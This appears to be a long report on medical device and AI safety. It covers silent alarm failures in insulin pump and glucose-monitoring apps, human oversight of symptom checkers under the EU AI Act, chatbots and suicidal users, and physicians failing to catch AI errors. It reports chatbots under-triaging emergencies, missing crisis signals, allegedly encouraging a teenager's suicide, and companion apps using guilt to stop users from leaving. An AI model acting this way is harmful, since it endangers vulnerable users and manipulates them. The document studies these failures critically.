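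The FDA added in its press release that users had thought their alerts were on. Missed alerts may have contributed to severe low glucose, severe high glucose, ketoacidosis and death, though the agency did not say how many cases there were. Courtney Lias, who directs the FDA office responsible for these products, said that changes to hardware or software can interrupt alerts even if the user has set everything up correctly.

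The FDA advised patients to check their alert settings at least once a month and after every system update or new accessory. It told them to turn off automatic system updates until the manufacturer had confirmed that its app worked with the new version, and to call technical support if alerts were missing or too quiet.

A monthly check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is a poor main safeguard. If an update silences the alarm on a random day and the user checks every 30 days, the alarm stays silent for 15 days on average, and someone who needs two alarms a week misses about four. Many of the causes are also temporary. A user who checks on Sunday afternoon will not notice that the phone goes into focus mode every night or that its sound goes to the car on the way to work.

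A patient who follows the advice to delay system updates also has a less secure phone while waiting, because the updates repair security flaws. The manufacturer can shorten the wait by testing its app on the preliminary versions that Apple and Google release to developers.

An app can do much of the checking itself. On Android, for example, it can find out whether the user has exempted it from battery saving. It could also check its permissions every day and warn the user when one disappears, or play a test sound and ask the user to tap the screen. Daily checks would cut the average silence in the example from 15 days to half a day.

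A daily check could catch a fault like the one in the Android app for InPen, an insulin pen that records doses. When a user deletes an app, Android also deletes its permission to override Do Not Disturb. According to MiniMed's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025), version 8.0.0 did not offer the override again when the user reinstalled the app, so someone who had chosen to override silent mode could lose that setting without knowing. The company found the fault in its own testing and had received no complaints by late October 2025. Reinstalling is a common fix for app problems, and Tandem had recommended it for its iPhone app a year earlier, so manufacturers should recognize that alarms can fail after a reinstall.

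### Apps that fail silently

Several recalls in 2025 and 2026 involved faults that checking the phone's settings would not have found. In May 2025 the glucose sensor company Dexcom corrected an iPhone app with 61,355 users. The app could freeze on an old glucose reading and stop triggering alerts, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) System* (2025). A receiver, watch or insulin pump with its own connection to the sensor kept getting new readings.

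Two months later Dexcom corrected a different fault. If the sensor's transmitter failed, the app ended the session and displayed "Start Sensor" or a similar message without sounding an alert. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* lists no injuries, but Dexcom's *Urgent Warning* reports 54,684 complaints potentially linked to the fault between October 2022 and May 2025. In April 2026 Dexcom corrected its iPhone app again because a minor file check could delay the processing of glucose readings. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026), readings queued while the app was in the background and flashed by when the user opened it.

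With each of these faults, a quiet phone could mean either that the patient's glucose was normal or that the app had stopped working. An app should therefore show how old each reading is and sound an alarm when readings stop.

A phone can warn the user that readings have stopped even if the app has crashed. Each time a reading arrives, the app can cancel its previous warning and schedule a new one for, say, 20 minutes later. If the app crashes, it cannot cancel the last warning, so the phone sounds it. On Android, the manufacturer would have to use a type of alarm that still goes off in Doze, the battery-saving mode. If the interval is too short, the warning could sound every time someone leaves the phone in another room, and people would soon turn the feature off.

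The system also has to work correctly when the signal returns. According to an FDA record copied by ItsRecalled, one version of Tandem's pump software misjudged the glucose trend around a gap in the sensor data when glucose was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. Abbott recalled its Lingo app in December 2026 partly because the sensor could lose its connection and not reconnect, according to Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (2026).

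### Dedicated devices fail too

Dedicated devices have also had serious alarm faults. The largest recent injury count is for the Tandem Mobi insulin pump. Some of these pumps detected blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). That is more than five times the count for the t:connect recall, but the counts can't be used to compare injury rates because the numbers of users and the periods differ.

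In two other recalls, a problem with the alarm hardware stopped the treatment. In July 2025 Tandem warned that faulty speaker wiring in some t:slim X2 pumps could cause an error that stopped insulin delivery. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* lists 59 injuries, and ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 700 adverse events. That October the company reported that the Mobi pump could falsely detect a vibration motor failure. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for that model, the pump then stopped delivering insulin and lost communication with both the glucose sensor and the phone app.

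An insulin pump that may be unable to sound an alarm is unsafe to use for long. But if the motor that delivers insulin still works, it would usually be safer to continue at the preset rate and warn the user through whichever channels remain. Stopping at once would certainly interrupt the insulin, and the pump might be unable to alert anyone that it had stopped.

Because of the faulty speakers, Tandem advised users to turn on the phone app's notifications as a backup. This was sensible advice, but the Mobi fault shows that a phone cannot relay an alarm from a pump that has stopped communicating with it and can only report the lost connection.

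### The chance that somebody hears an alarm

A phone alert helps only if the phone delivers it, the sound is audible where the user is, and the user notices it. For illustration, suppose the phone delivers 98 percent of alerts, 95 percent of those are audible, and the user notices 90 percent of the audible ones. The probability that an alert gets through is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.84.

The user misses 16 percent of alerts, although no single step fails more than 10 percent of the time. If the pump also has an alarm that the user notices 90 percent of the time, and the two alarms fail independently, the user misses both in 1.6 percent of cases (0.16 × 0.10 = 0.016), a tenth as many as without the pump alarm.

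Sleep undermines this result because the same sleeping person has to hear both alarms. Suppose a third of alarms come at night while the user is asleep, and the user notices 98 percent of audible alarms when awake but 74 percent when asleep. The average is still 90 percent for each device. The next table shows the recalculated misses, assuming the alarms are independent within each row.

| When the alarm sounds | User misses the phone | User misses both phone and pump |
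|---|---|---|
| Awake | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| Asleep | 31% | 8.1% |
| All alarms | 16% | 2.8% |

The overall figure rises from 1.6 to 2.8 percent, and almost all of the remaining misses happen at night. Even this is optimistic, because someone sleeping deeply enough to miss one alarm will probably miss the other. In the worst case, the user misses the phone alarm every night they sleep through the pump alarm, so the pump reduces misses during sleep only from 31 to 26 percent.

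The phone may also be less reliable at night. Android's Doze mode starts when an unplugged phone lies still on a bedside table. In the MiniMed Go app, turning off one setting for day and night kept missed-dose and high-glucose alerts from sounding at night, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2778-2026*. A manufacturer that tests alarms only during office hours would overestimate how well they work.

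A third alarm beside the same bed adds little, but a second person can add more, especially someone in another room or awake on a night shift. If a parent responds to 70 percent of night alarms independently of the sleeper, the share of cases in which both alarms go unanswered falls from 8.1 to 2.4 percent. The parent's alert, however, usually depends on the patient's phone, an internet connection and the manufacturer's server. In 2022 Medtronic recalled its Guardian apps because they could log themselves out of its online service and stop uploading data, according to RecallCheck's *Guardian iOS app (MMT-8200) and Guardian Android app (MMT-8201)*. The parent's app should therefore raise an alarm when data stop arriving, as well as when glucose is low.

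### Dividing functions between pump and phone

These failures suggest a division in which the treatment and its essential alarms work without the phone:

| Function | Dedicated device | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery and fallback to a preset rate | Always | Never needed |
| Alarms for stopped insulin, low battery and dangerous glucose | Sounds them first | Repeats them |
| Stopping a dose | Physical control | Additional control |
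| Starting a dose | Yes | Only with a phone lock and a confirmation |
| History, graphs and messages to relatives | Basic information | Yes |

This arrangement requires a larger pump or a second device to carry. People like small pumps, and Tandem designed the Mobi to be operated by smartphone, as MedTech Dive notes. A manufacturer can compromise by offering the same app on a device it controls. The MiniMed Go app runs either on the user's phone or on an "App Manager", a dedicated display device, according to the FDA's clearance documents. A user whose phone is unreliable could switch to the App Manager and keep the same screens. The App Manager would still need its own testing, since dedicated hardware can fail in simple ways. Bad foam or faulty assembly silenced the speaker in some Dexcom G6 receivers, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1943-2025*.

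If the phone does carry important functions, the manufacturer can limit which phones it supports. Tandem offers the Mobi's Android app only for models that have passed its testing, according to clearance documents from the FDA (2025). The manufacturer can also release updates gradually. MedTech Dive reported that in August 2025 Dexcom began recalling a G6 Android app that could close unexpectedly and miss alarms. Dexcom had halted the release when it found the fault, and just over 300 users had installed the app, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA highlights new Class I recall for Dexcom CGM app*. Tandem's faulty t:connect version was installed 85,863 times in a month. The cases differ in other ways too, but a fault that appears in ordinary use does less damage if few people have the update.

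Forced updates need the same care as any other stop. Because of the missing sensor alert, Dexcom told customers that old versions of its app would stop working after 20 August 2025. This protected people who would otherwise have ignored the notice, but anyone whose phone could not install the new version would lose the app. A manufacturer should make sure that those users have a receiver before the deadline.

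### Stopping a dose from the phone

Designers often add a confirmation step so that nobody stops a treatment by accident. The danger depends on how long the step takes. Suppose a pump is delivering a meal dose of insulin at 2 units a minute, one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the user realises the dose is wrong. During a two-second confirmation, the pump delivers another 0.07 units, which would lower glucose by less than 3 mg/dL. If the user spends a minute finding the phone, unlocking it and waiting for Bluetooth, the pump delivers another 2 units, which would lower glucose by 80 mg/dL.

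The connection therefore causes far more of the delay than the confirmation does. Still, stopping a bolus hardly needs a confirmation, because the user can give the rest later. Suspending all insulin does need one, because a user who does it by accident may not notice for hours. The suspension should also have a time limit, as Medtronic's automatic suspension does. Tandem requires users to set up phone security before they can give a bolus from the app. That is reasonable for starting insulin, but a designer could leave the stop button available on the locked screen.

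The app also has to distinguish between sending a stop command and stopping the pump. It should display "stopped" and the amount of insulin delivered only after the pump acknowledges the command. If no acknowledgement arrives within a few seconds, the app should prompt the user to press the control on the pump or, with a tubed pump, to detach the tube from the body. Detaching the tube stops delivery even if all the software has failed, but the user has to remember to reconnect it.

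### The clinician's phone

Clinicians also receive alerts on phones, and for them the main problem may be the small screen. In a hypothetical case, software in an intensive care unit proposes halving a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure and sends the proposal to a consultant at home. The phone shows a normal blood pressure and two buttons, "accept" and "reject". It does not show that the pressure fell both times the nurses reduced the drug that evening, or that the surgeon suspects bleeding. Accepting therefore looks reasonable to the consultant, who would have overridden the proposal after seeing both facts on the ward computer.

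A tired doctor may not scroll to a second page to find the missing facts. The app could put the recent trend, the current dose and the time of the last measurement above the buttons, and enable "accept" only after the doctor has opened the full record. The time is essential because a frozen screen can display a believable number, as Dexcom's users found. Hospitals often hide patients' names in notifications on locked phones for privacy, so alerts about two patients can look identical.

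If the current treatment can safely continue for ten minutes, the consultant can put the proposal on hold from the phone and call the nurse at the bedside. Changing the dose or switching off automatic control needs more context, so it should usually wait until the consultant has the full record or has spoken to someone who can see the patient. When the patient cannot wait that long, the nurse needs the authority and the controls to act without the consultant.

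## Overseeing a health app when no professional is present

A nurse at the bedside can act when a consultant on the phone is slow to reply, but someone checking their own symptoms at home often has nobody nearby who could recognise bad medical advice. The Ada Health app is a useful test case because its maker described in 2024 how the app works and where it thought the AI Act did not fit.

### How the Ada app works

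In its appendix to SVDGV's letter, Ada describes an app for people aged 16 and over who have no medical training and can read about as well as a 13- to 15-year-old. A guardian can answer for someone younger. After some demographic questions, the app asks about symptoms in a conversational style. The care it recommends ranges from managing at home to calling an ambulance. The user can save the result as a PDF and show it to a doctor.

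Ada tests every update of the app's medical reasoning on a large number of clinical cases. It releases the update only if the suggested conditions are accurate enough and few enough cases get advice that is too lenient or too cautious. During an assessment, the user is the only person present.

### The missing deployer

A private user is not a deployer under the Act, although MDCG (2025) notes that device law counts laypeople as users. Ada argues that a doctor who later reads the PDF is not a deployer either, because the doctor did not use the app or arrange for its use. This is probably right, though a hospital that offered the app to its patients under its own authority might well be a deployer.

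A hospital that deploys a system must assign competent people to oversee it, but nobody has that duty towards a private user. Ada therefore asked whether Articles 13 to 15 of the Act apply to its app.

The gap is narrower than Ada's question suggests. She would still have to build some means of oversight into the app, because Article 14(1) requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system while it is in use, whether or not there is a deployer, and a private user is a natural person. The gap is in Article 14(4), which lists the overseer's abilities and requires the provider to supply the system "to the deployer" in a way that makes them possible. A provider with no deployer could argue that the list does not apply.

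### Whether certification is enough

Ada proposes that a device certificate should count as compliance with the first three paragraphs of Article 14. It argues that a device can pass its assessment only if its benefits outweigh its risks and adequate measures are in place to reduce those risks. Ada regards those measures as an adequate equivalent of human oversight.

The argument has some merit. MDCG accepts that oversight can be a form of risk control, and it ranks safe design first among such controls, protective measures such as alarms second, and information for the user last. By that ranking, an app that reliably recognises a heart attack protects a layperson better than a stop button they would not know when to press.

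But the same guidance also gives reasons against the proposal. It says that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and it calls for manufacturers to comply fully with both laws. An assessment under device law alone may measure how often the app is wrong without identifying who would notice the errors.

*Safety of Triage Self-assessment Using a Symptom Assessment App for Walk-in Patients*, a German study, compared the Ada app's advice with a hospital's own triage for 378 emergency department patients in 2019 and 2020. The app recommended less urgent care than the hospital did for 34 of them (8.9 percent), and an expert panel judged the advice potentially hazardous for 20 (5.3 percent). A notified body might accept that rate given the app's benefits, but these patients were already in hospital, where staff assessed them whatever the app recommended. At home,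 the same error could go uncorrected. The study also left out the most urgent triage categories, so it is a poor guide to how the app handles emergencies. Later versions may perform differently.

The Digital Omnibus has since made something like Ada's proposal legally possible. Under recital 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission can limit a requirement of the AI Act where product law already provides equivalent protection. It must specify the products and the requirement, and must not lower the level of protection. Ada wanted the certificate to be enough, whereas the omnibus requires the Commission to compare the two laws first. Article 14 would be a difficult case, because device law has no matching list of abilities for an overseer.

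A reasonable compromise would be to let Ada use its existing risk file as evidence for Article 14, as long as the file explains who could notice the app giving one user bad advice and what that person could do about it.

### The user, the provider and the clinician as overseers

Users can provide some oversight of a health app themselves. They are always present, cost nothing and don't have to share their data with another person. Ada relies on users for part of its oversight. It tells them to interrupt the assessment and consult a professional if their symptoms get worse, and to see one if they are worried, whatever the result. This is sensible because users can feel a pain spreading before the app asks about it.

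The user usually cannot recognise that the app has overlooked a likely cause. This is most dangerous when the advice is too lenient. If the app wrongly sends someone to hospital, a doctor can correct the mistake, but someone wrongly told to stay at home has less reason to seek a second opinion.

Users can override a health app's advice, and some do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four studies of rule-based triage tools used by real patients. In one study, 53 percent of the users whom an American COVID-19 tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. This figure does not show how well users judge when to override an app. Some may have judged correctly that they were not that ill, while others may have taken a serious risk.

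The provider can see patterns that no single user could. But checking every assessment, which Ada feared it might have to do, would be expensive. Suppose an app handles 10,000 assessments a day and a doctor takes five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 104 doctors working eight-hour shifts, while reviewing 1 percent would take about one. The sample would miss 99 percent of individual errors and find the rest after most users had acted on the advice. Reviewers could still discover, for example, that many people misunderstand a particular question, which the provider could then correct for everyone.

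A provider can do some monitoring without access to individual answers. For example, if the share of users advised to seek emergency care halves after an update, the provider has reason to investigate. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) consider a hypothetical triage assistant built on another company's language model. When that company retrains its model, the assistant may start to escalate different cases even though its provider has changed nothing. Their plan includes revalidation and, in the meantime, a return to the last validated version.

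The provider seldom learns what happened to the user afterwards, so it may not know whether the app reassured someone correctly or missed a heart attack. It could send a questionnaire a few days later, but people who became seriously ill may be the least likely to answer. Linking the app to hospital records would work better but intrude more on users' privacy. Research provides little evidence either, because none of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed assessed adverse events. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, a study of Ada in an American emergency department, gives one reason: testing such an app on acutely ill people in the community would require a very large sample. A provider with many users could collect such a sample more easily than most researchers.

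A clinician can recognise medical errors in a single case in time to correct them. Khan and Saeed suggest that conversational systems for patients may need a mandatory route to a human. If the app in the example passed 5 percent of its assessments to a clinician for a ten-minute call, it would need about eleven clinicians a day on eight-hour shifts. A 40-minute wait would be acceptable for a rash but not for a suspected stroke, so the app should direct the most urgent cases straight to an ambulance. The clinician would also need a phone number and perhaps a name and location, and some people use an app to avoid giving these details.

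Escalation fails when the app misses a serious condition. For example, an app that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will not refer the case. Users should therefore be able to request a clinician at any point, whatever the app's assessment.

| Overseer | Most likely to notice | Cost | Delay | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Worsening symptoms | None | None | No further sharing |
| Provider | Patterns across many users | Modest for samples, very high for every case | Usually days or weeks | Reviewers may read health data |
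| Clinician | Medical errors in cases that reach them | High per case | Minutes or hours | Needs contact details |

### When the app halts itself

According to Ada's appendix to SVDGV's letter, the company's app automatically halts the assessment as soon as an answer indicates an emergency, such as suicidal thoughts or chest pain that may indicate a heart attack. It tells the user that the situation is serious and that they need medical attention right away. The user can then choose to continue.

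Such a halt is useful only if the app detects the emergency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a different product, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot, on clinician-written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot never underestimated the urgency. But in 33 of 64 responses about an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

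Those 64 responses came from only two medical scenarios, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the chatbot does not necessarily miss half of all emergencies. The kind of case it missed should still concern designers. In both scenarios, the danger lay in how the illness was progressing. In the asthma case, the chatbot identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then gave reasons to dismiss it. A halt that responds only to a list of classic symptoms could miss such cases too.

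Newer chatbots still sometimes recommend care that is not urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that three of them did so in 8, 16 and 22 percent of responses to high-risk respiratory questions.

Questions about emergencies should come first. If each question takes ten seconds and the one about chest pain is the 25th, the user reaches it after four minutes. The halt screen should have a button that calls the local emergency number, and it should not look like a crash, or the user may restart the app.

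One reason to let the user continue after a halt is that many halts will be false alarms. Suppose one assessment in 100 involves an emergency, and the app halts 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 assessments, it would halt 90 people with an emergency and 495 without one. If the app refused to continue, some of the 495 would start again and leave out the symptom that triggered the halt, such as chest pain, so the new assessment would lack the most important fact.

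Continuing past an emergency warning is dangerous if later answers can cancel it. A user who is warned of a possible heart attack, continues, and then reads that a pulled muscle is the most likely cause may stay at home. The app should recommend less urgent care only if later answers rule out the emergency. Otherwise, it should repeat the warning beside the result. Ada does not explain in its submission what happens to the warning after the user continues.

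Ada's two examples of an emergency also call for different responses. A person with chest pain loses little if the app stops asking questions, provided they call an ambulance, but a person with suicidal thoughts may want to keep talking.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

Unlike a symptom checker, which ends after its last question, a chatbot can continue a conversation for months. Some chatbots give health advice, while companion chatbots act as a friend or partner. Hauglid and Mahler (2023) observed in *Doctor Chatbot*, when the AI Act was still a draft, that companies often describe these products as information or wellness tools, which can keep them outside medical device law. They argued that even a chatbot intended as therapy might fall into the lowest device class, because the classification rules did not account for harm from automated conversation. It would then be exempt from the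 Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight. They acknowledged that official guidance from 2019 suggested the highest class for some therapy software.

Ending a conversation with a suicidal person may remove the only support they have at that moment. Continuing can also do harm, for example if the chatbot agrees with the person's hopeless thoughts or the person talks to it instead of calling someone. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, repeatedly telling him to seek help was not enough to keep him safe.

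In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. The models may do this if the user asks, or in extreme cases when a user persists with harmful or abusive requests after several attempts at redirection. Anthropic instructed them not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The company introduced the feature mainly because it was uncertain whether its models have welfare that deserves protection, and not as a medical safeguard. A user whose chat ends can start a new one immediately.

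The exception for people at risk is right, but it only works if the app recognises them, and an abusive user may also be suicidal. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to an American suicide helpline, appeared in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. In another case, when a man described thinking about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none of the 16 when his message also included normal laboratory results, which do not make suicide less likely. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots on depression in older people. ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 of 30 and Doubao in 4 of 30.

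A referral also has to lead to help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied this in a randomised trial, published in 2019, among users of Koko, an online mental health app. When software identified a post that suggested a crisis, the app offered the user crisis services. Only about a fifth of these users said they were very likely to use them. Common reasons for reluctance were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Some users, chosen at random, also received a short automated exchange that addressed such reasons. Among those who answered a follow-up, reported use of crisis services was 23 percent higher in this group. But fewer than half answered, and the trial did not measure whether anyone was safer.

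Transferring everyone to a person would require a large workforce. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Talking to a million people a week for 20 minutes each would require about 8,300 staff working 40 hours a week.

OpenAI has introduced a narrower handoff for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If its software detects possible self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case and can alert the parent. The parent may be in the same house, but may also be part of what is distressing the child, and the review lets a stranger read a private conversation. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts that includes referral to a crisis service,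 but does not require a live transfer.

A chatbot can stop a role-play or refuse a harmful subject without closing the conversation. It can keep replying briefly and supportively, and stay available until the person confirms that they have reached someone, so that they can return to the conversation if the helpline does not answer. The Koko trial gives this approach some indirect support, because a short further exchange seemed to help people accept a referral.

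Users also need to be able to leave, because leaving is the one stop control that every user has. Emotional pressure to stay weakens that control. In 2025, De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported that when users said goodbye to six popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies used guilt or other emotional pressure to prolong the conversation.

### Closing a whole service

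Woebot Health shut down its mental health chatbot on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Staff had written its replies in advance, so it was more predictable than a chatbot that generates them. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Rules meant to make an app safe can therefore contribute to its closure, and its users may then move to a general chatbot that no regulator has assessed.

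A 2017 trial that Darcy co-authored provides some evidence that Woebot helped people. Among its 70 young adults, symptoms of depression fell more over two weeks in those who used Woebot than in those who received an e-book about depression. But the trial does not show that losing the app made anyone ill, because people may keep using techniques they have learned. To establish harm, researchers would have to measure former users' symptoms before and after the closure and compare them with those of a similar group who kept their app.

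Research on companion apps that closed or changed has mostly recorded distress among users. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023. Their reactions ranged from indifference to grief, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika, which removed erotic role-play from its companion app in February 2023 but kept the app running. In Reddit posts, users mourned the companion they had known and described the new version as a different or lesser companion.

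This distress was real to the people who reported it, but neither study shows how common it was among all users or whether it led to lasting illness, self-harm or more use of health services. People who felt the loss strongly were probably more likely to post about it or answer a survey. Closures may still be unsafe, particularly for someone who relied on a companion to cope with suicidal thoughts.

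A provider that is closing a chatbot can reduce users' distress without waiting for better studies. It can stop accepting new users, give several weeks' notice, let people export their conversations and tell them where else to find support. The app should still display crisis contacts after the chatbot stops replying, because a former user may open it when distressed without knowing that the service has closed. If the provider is closing the service because the chatbot is dangerous, it should switch off the harmful function immediately rather than give long notice, and keep the crisis contacts and users' records available.

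## Designing expert review and override of AI output

Unlike a private app user, a hospital that runs medical AI has experts who can recognise and replace a wrong output. These experts can prevent harm only if they see the case, detect the error, have the time and authority to change the output, and do so before it takes effect.

Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met. A radiologist can't correct a scan that the software has ruled out and removed from the reading list. A junior doctor may see that a dose is wrong but lack the authority to change it. A pharmacist who notices the error after the patient has swallowed the tablet can only limit the harm.

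Suppose 90 percent of a system's errors reach an expert, who recognises 60 percent of those and corrects 90 percent of the recognised errors in time. Review then stops about 49 percent of all errors (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.90). A faster override control that let the expert correct every recognised error in time would raise the total to 54 percent. Keeping the original control but helping the expert recognise 80 percent of the errors that reach them would raise it to 65 percent. Designers should therefore find the weakest step before improving the override control.

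### Monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into four steps: monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. Its radiology example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans, highlights suspect areas and gives a probability of bleeding. The table shows the four steps for one scan and for the hospital as a whole.

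| Step | The radiologist, with one scan | The hospital, across many scans |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Detects a false alarm or a missed bleed | A clinical safety officer follows trends on a dashboard |
| Assess risk | Judges that the error endangers the patient | The safety officer considers whether a pattern of errors leads to over- or undertreatment |
| Decide | Decides to override the output | A governance committee limits the software to certain patient groups |
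| Intervene | Changes the report | The clinical lead suspends the software for the affected uses and reports to the vendor |

In this framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A radiologist might overlook the bleeding probability on a crowded screen, or see "30 percent" and feel reassured when most scans with that score need urgent attention. Intervening requires an overseer with the skill, authority and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available.

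Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four uses of AI, including automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In a hiring example, they found that responsibility could fall between two designated overseers. A hospital could have the same problem if the radiologist and the safety officer each expected the other to report a recurring error. They tested whether people could use the template, but not whether using it prevents harm.

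### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

In a randomised trial published in November 2026, most participants failed at the monitoring step. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. In fact the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand, so that it got worse with each block of ten recordings:

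- in the first block it was right nine times out of ten, with one false alarm;
- in the second it was right six times, with three false alarms and one missed abnormality;
- in the third it was right five times, with three false alarms and two missed abnormalities;
- in the fourth it was wrong every time, and the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened to the recording and classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second group to catch more errors, because forming their own view first should make people process the evidence rather than accept the AI's recommendation.

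Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Accepting every recommendation in the last block would have scored zero, so participants overrode many wrong ones. But in the last three blocks, they were less accurate with the AI than the second group was before seeing its recommendation.

Classifying before seeing the AI's recommendation did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who classified first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The classify-first group's unaided accuracy did not fall significantly across the blocks, so neither tiredness nor the mismatched pictures can easily explain the whole decline. At least some of them abandoned correct answers after the AI contradicted them. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell before their trust in the AI did.

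After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

Faults in an AI are hard for a doctor to detect partly because a few recordings provide too little evidence. Suppose a doctor is right about 75 percent of heart sounds, and the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. The doctor will disagree with a 90 percent accurate AI on about three recordings in ten. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60 percent, they will disagree on about four or five. Nobody could confidently detect a fault from one or two extra disagreements, but a hospital that pooled 1,000 recordings would see a clear rise, from about 300 disagreements to 450. This strongly supports the hospital-wide monitoring in Gaube's framework. Schlicker and colleagues also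 suggest that hospitals and manufacturers are better placed than busy clinicians to detect such shifts.

Most participants did not report a decline in the last block. Statistical uncertainty can't explain this, because an AI that was always wrong would have disagreed with the same doctor on seven or eight recordings out of ten.

The trial has important limits. Of the participants described as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in supervised practice and only 11 were experienced, although adjusting for experience did not change the conclusions. They worked in a quiet room with headphones and had no patient to examine. The AI's performance also declined much faster than it would with most real faults, and the blocks always came in the same order. A slower decline might be harder to notice, but a doctor who had the patient's other results might notice a decline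 sooner.

An earlier experiment with mammograms also found that experts often follow wrong advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A hospital that relied on its most senior radiologists would therefore still have missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

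### Errors that survive in discharge summaries

Unlike classifying a sound, reviewing a document can mean checking dozens of separate statements. Some hospitals use language models to draft discharge summaries, which record what happened to a patient in hospital and what should happen next. A doctor then edits and signs the draft.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that compared 58 AI-drafted documents with 59 conventional ones. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the patient's record did not support, but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

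An invented symptom may conflict with what the doctor remembers about the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look plausible. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. Once the model writes out one of these in full, the doctor no longer sees that the original was ambiguous.

The reviewers in this trial rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

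A light edit may mean that the draft was good or that the doctor read it carelessly. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions in which junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-drafted summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones, so judging the summaries by how often they were edited would have made the AI's seem better.

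*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information remained the main problem with a widely available summarising tool, and noted that omissions are harder to detect than invented statements. A doctor who checks every sentence of a summary against the record can still miss an allergy that the summary leaves out.

Other evidence is more favourable. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) summarises a study of 384 discharges in which physicians used the AI's text in 57 percent of their final notes. It concludes that the drafts may ease burnout if doctors review them carefully, and that missing details are the main concern. But careful review takes time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, doctors who edited AI drafts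 finished summaries about a minute faster on average, with an uncertainty range from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower.

An interface can direct the doctor's attention to errors that people tend to miss. It could show the original abbreviation beside its expansion, link each statement to the note it came from, and list current medicines, allergies and pending tests that the AI draft leaves out. The hospital can compare a sample of unedited drafts with the signed versions to see which errors the doctors left in.

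### Asking for the expert's judgment first

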